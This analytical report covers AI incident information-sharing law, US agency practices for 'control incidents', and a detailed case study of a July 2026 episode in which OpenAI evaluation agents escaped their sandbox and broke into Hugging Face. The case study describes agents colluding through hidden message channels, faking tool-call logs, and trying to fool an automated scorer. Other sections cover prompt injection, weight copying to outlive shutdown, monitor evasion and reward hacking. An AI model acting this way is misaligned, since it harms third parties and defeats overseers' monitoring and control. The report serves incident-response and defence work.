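Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* gives the dates of the Act's first lapse, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* confirms that the Act was extended to 30 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that President Trump signed the latest stopgap on 2 September and that Congress had not agreed on a replacement by the start of December. Another stopgap looked likely, but it would extend the Act only if Congress included an extension in it.

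MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that 35 business associations had backed a section of the House's defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill, after a vote to start failed 50 to 46 in July. According to Federal News Network, the main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who wants the renewal to address free speech concerns.

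If the Act lapses again, companies may still share information, but without its protections. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that anything a company shared before a lapse stays covered. Wiley Rein notes that the February 2026 renewal was retroactive to the first lapse, so it protected companies that had kept sharing. Those companies could not have known that at the time, and Congress might not do it again.

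A 2002 law offers a narrower fallback with no expiry date. It keeps information about critical infrastructure confidential if the company requests this when submitting the information to the Department of Homeland Security. A bank could probably use it when reporting an attack on its payment systems, but a small retailer could not use it to report a chatbot that leaks data.

### Other places to send a report

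| Channel | What it accepts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems | CISA and whoever the label allows |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Attacks and accidents involving AI systems | Contributors, after MITRE removes identifying details |
| AI Incident Database | Published reports of harm or near harm from AI | Anyone |
| Existing industry sharing centres | Threats to their members | Members |
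| Gold Eagle | Software vulnerabilities that AI has found | Government agencies, software makers and operators |
| SAFE (proposed) | AI security incidents and near misses | Still to be settled |

MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue, opened its incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. The scheme suits the insurer's case because it accepts confidential reports of this kind of attack, and contributing companies can learn from each other's reports.

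The AI Incident Database's editors work mainly from published accounts, so an attack that a company fixes without disclosing it will probably never appear there. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, but part of that rise could be due to more journalists covering AI. The figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often companies suffer prompt injection, and there seems to be no published count of the AI incident reports that CISA or MITRE receives.

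The US government has also planned an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. ISACs are bodies through which companies, usually in one industry, exchange warnings. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI-ISAC to spread "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure, and assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the national cyber director, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026 a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not seem to have launched since.

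EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced the launch of a body called AI-ISAC in October 2025. This is probably separate from the government's centre, which Andersen was still discussing as unfinished more than three months later. A company that finds an "AI-ISAC" online should check who runs it before sending anything confidential.

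IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that existing information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) should handle information about AI threats. IT-ISAC is one of these centres, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is reasonable because the centres already have members, confidentiality rules and staff whom companies trust. Their weakness is that most serve only one industry. If an attack on a popular model hit a hospital and then an insurer, the warning would have to pass from one centre to another.

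The White House launched Gold Eagle in July 2026 as an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", according to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. It is meant to check and prioritise the large number of ordinary software flaws that AI models now find. It passes them on through an existing disclosure platform, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle is mostly irrelevant here, and it is the wrong place to report the insurer's badly designed search, because that is a fault in one company's own system.

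The same ambiguity affects a White House task force. On 12 November 2026, it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report "AI-powered" attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). In such attacks the attacker uses AI, but the victim may not have an AI system. CISA is not part of the task force, and experts said its absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). Companies may reasonably wonder whether CISA will remain the right place to report.

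### Why companies share, and why they hold back

Supporters of sharing often cite Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. Wiley Rein credits cooperation between companies and the FBI with containing the intruders in the United States, and says this cooperation produced information for 80 other countries. The case for sharing may be stronger for AI incidents than for conventional intrusions like this one, because thousands of companies use the same few models, and a technique that works on one assistant has a fair chance of working on another.

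Reports of near misses, in which an agent tests a boundary but fails to cross it, may be the most valuable. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs observes in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that nobody publishes these cases, although other operators could learn from them. SAFE, proposed by the Open Secure AI Alliance, would collect them confidentially. Existing systems for reporting software flaws handle near misses badly because there may be no flaw to patch or assign an identifier to.

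Privacy is a common reason companies withhold incident information. Prompts and answers contain a lot of personal data, and sending them to the government may further harm customers already affected by the incident. The insurer can manage this problem by describing the technique without naming customers. Protecting privacy is harder when personal data is part of the attack, such as when an attacker impersonates a real patient in messages to a hospital's AI assistant.

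Companies also worry about liability, and the evidence on how much the Act helps is mixed. Denis Calderone, also of Suzu Labs, says in Alger's (2026) *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* that some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, the lapse had little real effect. Neither gives figures, and both could be right if a few cautious companies stopped while most carried on. A six-week lapse is also a weak test of the Act's effect, since many companies expected Congress to renew it. Repeated short renewals could do more damage, because a legal department may decide that a sharing programme isn't worth reviewing every three months.

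The hardest objection to answer is that these companies compete. The antitrust exemption lets rivals exchange warnings legally but gives them no incentive to do so. If a model developer reports a weakness, competitors can use it to promote their own products, and a security company may prefer to sell what it knows. Removing names may not hide who wrote a detailed report, because so few companies build leading models. SAFE's draft rules would stop any single vendor from controlling the findings, which addresses concerns about bias but not the commercial reasons for withholding information.

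Companies that use AI but don't sell models have less to lose from sharing incident information. A rival would gain little from learning that the insurer's search permissions were too broad. The insurer's main obstacles are practical, and it can deal with them before an incident by having its lawyers approve a report template, authorizing someone to send it at night, and checking that its contract with the model provider allows it to disclose prompts and logs.

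## Government practices for incidents that an AI system causes

An attacker caused the insurer's leak, but an AI agent can do similar damage on its own, for example by breaking into another company's server to help it finish a task. On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, published ten voluntary practices for such cases in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI, and a recent executive order told federal agencies to use it in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

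The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Such an agent may be more dangerous during testing than the product customers eventually use. The practices followed a summer in which several developers admitted that their models, including those behind the July intrusion at Hugging Face, had escaped test environments.

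### Control incidents and near-misses

In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so the operator doesn't need to have forbidden the exact action in advance. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

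"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys a prompt injection or acts on a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model, NIST, NSA and CISA treat its actions as instructed and don't count them as a control incident.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. If a developer's agent breaks into another company's server, the developer has a control incident and the other company has a cybersecurity incident. But an agent can also cause a control incident by moving machinery or making a payment without authorisation, which may not be a cybersecurity incident.

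The table applies the definitions to four invented events.

| Event | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A test agent finds a badly configured server, reaches the internet through it and downloads the answers to its test | Control incident | Nobody told it to leave the test environment |
| Hidden text on a web page tells an agent to send out its passwords, and the agent obeys | Not a control incident | An attacker directed the action, so this is an AI security incident |
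| An agent finds a working payroll password in its files but never uses it | Near-miss | The agent broke no limit, but it could easily have used the password |
| An operator tells an agent to do whatever it takes to free disk space, and it deletes a colleague's old files | Borderline | The instruction was broad, but there was probably an implicit rule against deleting other people's files |

The last case depends partly on whether the operator's instruction "directed" the deletion and partly on whether the deletion was significant. If the colleague had a backup, many organisations would treat the deletion as a minor mistake. The agencies recommend giving agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and restrictions, which would settle most of these cases in advance. They also tell organisations to write their own criteria and severity scores, and they leave further work on scoring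 for the future.

Some events have mixed causes. Suppose hidden text tells an agent only to open a web page, and the agent then uses a password it finds there. The agencies say only that an injection would not be the "primary cause" of a control incident, so a team could reasonably classify the password use as one. It is also unclear whether an agent that persuades another agent to break a rule counts as an adversarial source.

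The press release from NSA (2026) defines control incidents differently, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. This definition would exclude an agent that escapes its test environment but affects nothing outside it, and would seem to include one that obeys a prompt injection. An organisation that records control incidents should use the definition in the joint document.

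### The ten practices

The agencies group the practices into five stages. They assign the decision to start or resume work to senior leadership. The other tasks in the last column would usually need a manager's authority.

| Stage | Practices | What management has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Judge the risk before work starts; approve a control policy, severity criteria and drills |
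| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Settle what each agent may do and who watches it |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Stopping the activity | Authorise automatic shutdowns in advance; pay for evidence storage |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before agents resume | Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains |
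| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Decide who sends each report and what it may disclose |

Many of the practices include the codes of matching entries in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so an organisation that already uses the framework can add the practices to its existing plan.

NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations preparing for incidents to expect that AI agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Each agent should therefore have only the access its task requires, run where possible on infrastructure that the organisation discards afterwards, and connect only to permitted network addresses, through a monitored gateway. Agents should communicate with one another only through intended channels, since they could otherwise coordinate unnoticed.

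The organisation should also look for ways an agent could keep running after a shutdown. The agencies are most concerned about agents copying a model's weights or running the model where nobody monitors it. If an agent had copied the weights to an outside server, the copy could still run after the organisation stopped the original.

Both people and AI systems should attack the controls to test them before the organisation relies on them. The agencies allow AI systems to do this only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems, because the testing agent might itself cause a control incident.

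The agencies recommend that an organisation assess the risks before a training run, evaluation or deployment, though one assessment can cover several runs. Work should start only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. This puts a named group in charge of the decision, but "satisfied" is a weak standard for a company in a hurry to release a product. The agencies also recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators, who could challenge the decision if leadership gives them enough information.

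National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary of the government practices, lists four layers to monitor for incidents: the model, the harness (the software that gives the model its tools), the host computer and the network. If an agent copies a confidential file to an outside server, its reasoning may reveal the plan, the harness records the tool call, and the host records that a program opened the file. The network log shows the transfer even if the agent's reasoning never mentioned it.

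The agencies also suggest planting canaries, such as a false password that no agent has any reason to use. If the password is used, an agent has probably got past its limits. OWASP's guide also describes "canary" questions, but those test whether a rented model has changed.

Agents should not be able to access the monitoring processes or alter the logs. A monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's output, so the agencies advise treating that output as a possible attack on the monitor.

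**Respond.** The agencies want organisations to have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. Shutting down when a monitor fails is sensible because an agent that crashed its monitor could otherwise keep working unobserved. But a crashed logging server could also halt an expensive training run when the agent had done nothing wrong. Management has to accept such false alarms beforehand, or staff will be tempted to override the shutdown.

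According to the National Law Review, the organisation should automatically stop the agent's run and pause similar agents, which may have the same fault. It should then revoke any credentials the agent reached, because a stolen password can still work after the agent's process ends. It should also rebuild compromised environments and remove hidden ways back in.

The evidence to keep includes the model's weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training), the test environment, logs, and actions the controls rejected. Rejected actions are easy to overlook, but they can show when an agent began testing its limits. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a related model might share the same fault.

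### What to confirm before work resumes

Most of the recovery stage consists of checks before agents start again. In National Law Review's summary, the organisation has to confirm that:

- the weights, harness code, software images and tool settings come from verified copies
- someone has patched or reported each vulnerability that the agent exploited
- the monitors, logs, network restrictions, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work
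- the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident
- there is a written record of the decision to restart and the risk that remains

The team can check whether the new controls would have caught the incident by replaying the agent's recorded steps through them. This is more reliable than repeating a prompt injection attack, because the recorded steps stay the same. But the replay only tests the route the agent took. A capable agent may find another, so the team should also test variations.

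An incident during training can also teach the model to repeat the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If an agent gets full marks by stealing the answers and the developer keeps that attempt in the training data, training will reward the theft. Penalising only the thefts that a monitor catches could make matters worse, because the model may learn to hide its thefts.

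The agencies' solution is "training-safe recovery", which means that the organisation's recovery procedure must not reinforce the behaviour behind the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. The organisation could, for example, remove the attempt from the training data, close the loophole, and return to a checkpoint saved before the behaviour began. This would discard some training, and the team may struggle to find out when the behaviour began. CoSAI's and OWASP's procedures mainly concern systems already in use, so they are little help with this decision.

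### Reporting

Reporting can begin before recovery is complete. The organisation notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. The organisation also shares timelines and transcripts with their responders and meets any legal duty to report to CISA or law enforcement.

A company can then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA. National Law Review notes that these reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since a description of the breached system alone would not explain the agent's behaviour. Companies should get legal advice first, because NIST and the NSA are outside the Department of Homeland Security, and a report sent only to them may not get liability protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

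The last practice is sharing details with the public. The Vanguard USA describes this as sharing where appropriate and as early as feasible, while National Law Review describes it as sharing when and where required. A company with no legal duty to publish would need to do more to follow the first version.

The same lawyers expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and they expect the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That prospect is a good reason for a company to record why it chose not to follow a practice. The lawyers also warn that keeping weights, reasoning and rejected tool calls may conflict with existing rules on retention and privacy. A pending Senate bill would create a narrower legal duty by requiring large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

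### Industry's part and the main objections

Industry commented on the practices through Task Group 8 of NIST's AI consortium, which works on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. NIST also drew on its own experience testing advanced models. Developers know how their training systems work, so their comments are valuable, but they also have an interest in keeping the practices flexible and voluntary.

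In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga argues that NIST's document neglects the organisations that agents harm. He counts roughly 30 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, about half of which affected an outside party. None of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He puts the true total at more than 80, but this is his own tally, and his company may benefit if customers decide they need more protection.

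The best reply is that victims already have guidance. An agent breaking into a server is an intrusion to them, and NIST's general incident response document covers intrusions whoever or whatever carries them out. The critic himself advises victims to report it as a cybersecurity incident. Developers are also in the best position to prevent the next incident, so it makes sense to address them first. The agencies tell developers to notify affected parties and set up channels to receive their reports. They also say the practices may apply to companies that deploy agents, and NSA encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

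This reply is weaker for victims who find out late. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. If one of them first heard of a breach after 84 days, it would have six days to save the earliest records. A company that buys an agent can put a notification deadline in the contract, but a company with no connection to the developer has no such contract and would need to keep its most important access logs for longer.

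The critic also objects that the definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection and backdoors. Separating these attacks from uninstructed actions is useful once the cause is known. After an injection, a team restricts what input outsiders can give the agent, but after an uninstructed action it may need to change the agent's training or permissions. In the first hour, responders often won't know the cause, so they should stop the agent and preserve what it read before classifying the incident.

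His other objection is that the four monitoring layers omit records of identity and access. A deployed agent usually acts through an account or a token (a digital credential that lets it use another service). That service keeps its own log of what the agent did, and the agent normally can't edit that log. If an agent's harness recorded only "updated customer file", the customer database's log could show that the agent had opened 4,000 files.

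Elsewhere, the agencies tell organisations to limit each agent's permissions and revoke credentials after an incident, and according to ExecutiveGov they cite a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. In a closed test environment, the developer also controls the computer and the network, so it may have less need for separate access records. But limiting a token doesn't show how an agent uses it. The critic is right on this point, and any organisation whose agents use real accounts should treat access logs as a fifth layer.

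### NIST's plans for wider guidance

NIST has plans for incidents outside training and evaluation. On 2 November 2026 it announced Internal Report 8621, which covers a workshop held on 14 May. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups took part. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to SP 800-61, the agency's general incident response guidance, as an area for future work.

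MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes how NIST might divide the update. Part A, which NIST is considering, would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The insurer's prompt injection would belong in Part A, while Air Canada's misleading chatbot and a deployed agent that deletes a database without being told to would belong in Part B. Part B would fill a gap, since attackers start all the incidents used as examples in the current guidance.

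At the workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, sorted incidents by the AI system's role. The system may be the target, or someone may use it to deceive people. An attacker could use it to write convincing phishing messages, and a defender could use it to run a honeypot, a decoy that lures intruders. Sorting by role separates attacks on AI systems from attacks that only use AI. A phishing campaign written by a chatbot needs an ordinary phishing response, even if the target company owns no AI.

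Dividing the guidance could force a team to choose between Part A and Part B before it knew whether there was an attacker. NIST could avoid this by giving both parts the same opening steps for containment and evidence.

Workshop participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services. Participants therefore discussed containment based on permissions. For example, if an agent can use email, a payment system and a file store, the responder would withdraw its access to all three, wherever the agent is running.

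They also wanted better management of the accounts and permissions that agents use, which supports the critic's point about access records. But they noted that conventional monitoring, including identity monitoring, may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Investigators can learn from an access log that an agent opened 4,000 files, but not why, so they also need records of its prompts and reasoning. NIST plans to examine whether its log management guidance should cover this kind of evidence.

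### Japan's approach

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has published an AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) for policymakers and for organisations that deploy and operate AI systems, including their senior managers and security response teams. It extends incident response to malfunctions, including those not caused by an attacker.

Japan AISI assumes that incidents will happen and puts more weight on limiting the damage. It argues that existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not deal adequately with AI systems when nobody can observe the reasons for their decisions or control their abnormal behaviour. A company that can't tell how far a fault has spread may have to shut down everything, including parts that still work.

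AI-IRS evaluates AI systems on observability, which is the ability to see what the system is doing, and controllability, which is the ability to contain it. Suppose a bank's assistant starts giving wrong loan advice. With good records and separate controls, the bank could find the affected customers and turn off only the loan advice. Without them, it might have to turn off the whole assistant and contact every customer who had used it.

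The institute says that AI-IRS is not a list of best practices, so a company would still need detailed procedures from elsewhere. The two criteria are most useful before a company buys an AI system, when it can still ask the supplier to show how to turn off one function and which records the company would receive after a failure.

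## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion measured against the guidelines

CoSAI's five case studies contain no real response to an AI incident. The Hugging Face intrusion provides one, and both the company whose agents caused it and the company they broke into have published accounts. NIST's incident response reference, OWASP's guide and CoSAI's framework were already available, so the response can fairly be compared with them. The US agencies' practices for control incidents came out three months later, so they can't be used to judge what anyone did in July, but the intrusion is still a good test of whether the advice in them would help.

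OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's first disclosure mention neither CoSAI nor OWASP. The case therefore shows how well the advice fits a real incident, but not whether companies that follow it do better.

### What happened and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

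| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious network activity, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
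| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
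| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model behind most of the attack, and related models |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

The accounts differ on some dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, puts the first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July. Hugging Face dates the start of the campaign to 9 July because it counts the agents' preparations on another company's servers.

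The outside investigators were two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual cybersecurity filters.

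These numbers are estimates. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had to let AI agents do much of the reading. They did not examine OpenAI's response to the incident. Most of what is known about that response comes from OpenAI, although the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

### Classifying the incident from each side

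| Document | OpenAI's side | Hugging Face's side |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, SP 800-61 | Cybersecurity incident, because the agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems | Cybersecurity incident |
| CoSAI's framework | Nearest type: rogue agentic AI | Nearest type: unauthorised access |
| OWASP's guide | AI incident, but no procedure fits | AI incident, but no procedure fits |
| CISA's playbook | Within scope | Probably within scope, though the agents broke into ordinary servers |
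| US practices of October 2026 | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident, not a control incident |

CoSAI's only example of "rogue agentic AI" is an assistant that closes a curtain at the wrong moment. If OpenAI had used this category in its incident register, the entry would not have conveyed the incident's scale. "Unauthorised access" better describes what happened to Hugging Face and would have led its staff to sensible steps. The agents got in by uploading a malicious dataset that exploited the software processing it. A hurried analyst might have classed this as "data poisoning" and wasted time checking models for altered behaviour, although the dataset did not corrupt a model.

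OWASP's definition covers both sides of the intrusion because an AI system's behaviour caused the harm. However, OWASP's three procedures all deal with attacks on AI, and here the AI system was the attacker. Hugging Face could still have used OWASP's method for tracing how far damage spread, since it depends on how systems are connected, regardless of who broke in.

The October definition fits OpenAI's side of the incident well because the agents' instructions were clear. According to METR, the instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw in the target software. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope but joined in anyway.

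The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply here because the agents could assign each other work through the message channel. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and when METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. If another agent's message counted as an instruction from an adversary, some of the 700 agents would be classed as instructed and others as uninstructed, even though they took part in the same attack. It makes more sense to classify the group's behaviour as a whole and ask whether any person directed it.

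None of these labels determines who is legally responsible. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under US computer crime law and compared the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped the lab.

### Detection

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message channel and gaining unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, responders investigated an alert, correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and said the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, they found a serious compromise of an internal service, but the incident response managers did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

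OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

The guidance available at the time would have helped only partly. CoSAI tells companies to log what agents do, which OpenAI was already doing, but sets no threshold for when an agent's unexpected action becomes an incident. OWASP asks whether an event looks like an attack or a malfunction. The event on 27 June looked like a normal cybersecurity test, which is probably why it seemed harmless.

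OpenAI says the monitoring it now runs on models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for. An extra alert would also have helped only if OpenAI had responded better than it did in June. Under its new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. That will help only if they no longer let activity continue because it is part of OpenAI's own evaluation.

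Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It uses language models to sort security alerts, and several related signals revealed the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a second-hand summary of the company's later report, several tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had connected them or raised their priority in time. Both accounts can be true if the signals were connected late.

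The attack took place mostly over a weekend. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers. An alert that waited until the next working day would have come far too late. OWASP had suggested paying for outside monitoring at nights and weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

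### Evidence

Both companies kept enough evidence to reconstruct most of the attack. OpenAI preserved the compromised service's storage on 5 July before rebuilding the service, which matches CoSAI's advice to copy evidence before erasing anything. It later kept the message archive, the agents' transcripts and the research model's weights. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own platform's records to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

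METR found that the agents had faked records of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR noticed were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. CoSAI lists tool calls among the things to log, and this case shows why one copy of the log is not enough. Hugging Face's platform logs provided a separate record of what the agents did there.

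Each company also had information that the other lacked. Hugging Face inferred from the files the agents opened that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A victim that relied only on its own logs might protect the wrong files next time.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own servers, which also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Meghnagi and colleagues at Deloitte had advised companies to arrange such a model in advance, and this case strongly supports that advice. METR's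 investigators ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access.

METR's AI analysts worked quickly but made mistakes. They missed a large amount of data in one draft and invented differences between two datasets in another. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. When an agent used stolen credentials to propose a code change and gave it a harmless-sounding description, the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the analyst did this on purpose, but the omission is still a good reason to follow the agencies' later advice to cross-check findings with models from a different family.

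### Containment and removal

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. OWASP's example deadline for starting to contain a critical incident is 15 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the responders did not yet know how serious the problem was. But the delay of five and a half hours gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and create a new administrator account.

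In the first hours of 20 July, once OpenAI understood the situation, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. They also blocked the evaluation from running and, at first, cut off all outbound network access from the research environment. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down every workload involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Yet on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found one more copy from the same family still running. A company that may need to withdraw a model should therefore keep a list of where every version runs.

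OpenAI's measures were similar to CoSAI's containment advice for agents, but that advice concerns one misbehaving agent, and in this intrusion hundreds were sharing what they had learned. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping only the original agents would not have prevented this, so responders also need to search shared storage for anything that later agents could use.

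Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. NIST recommends these conventional steps, and they suited the case because most of what the agents exploited at Hugging Face was ordinary software and excessive permissions. According to noze, the agents' network access was cut on 13 July, more than two days after they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the time of the first alert, so there is no way to tell how much of that period was slow detection and how much was slow containment.

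### Notification

Hugging Face went public three days after the attack ended, while it was still working out whether any customer data was affected. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, promised to contact affected parties and advised all its users to replace their access tokens. This was sensible because users could protect themselves without waiting for the investigation. Hugging Face later reported that the damage to customers was limited to five datasets, all apparently connected with the test the agents were taking.

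The two companies discovered the connection almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its response. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

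OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found that name. If Hugging Face found it before 17 July, when OpenAI first got in touch, the two companies could have made the connection three days earlier by comparing technical traces, and OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation before the agents' actions on 19 July. CISA's playbook encourages this kind of exchange, but in the published accounts the companies made the connection directly between themselves.

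OpenAI published its first account the day after making the connection. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. It said it was notifying the owners of these services but gave no dates. Its technical report still does not name one of the services. The report also does not mention any contact with CISA or law enforcement, though there may have been some.

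### Restart

OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July. By the next day it had rebuilt the service, removed shared passwords and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. Three attempts to reach outside addresses then failed. OpenAI first restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and within minutes of midnight on 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

CoSAI had advised companies to fix the underlying vulnerability and then retry the attack. OpenAI had repaired a flaw but not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for another. Three failed attempts were weak evidence that the repair would hold, particularly against agents that could keep trying for days and share their results.

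OpenAI also left the tasks unchanged. It later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message channel. Removing them before the restart might have reduced the pressure to cheat, although it would not have made the environment secure.

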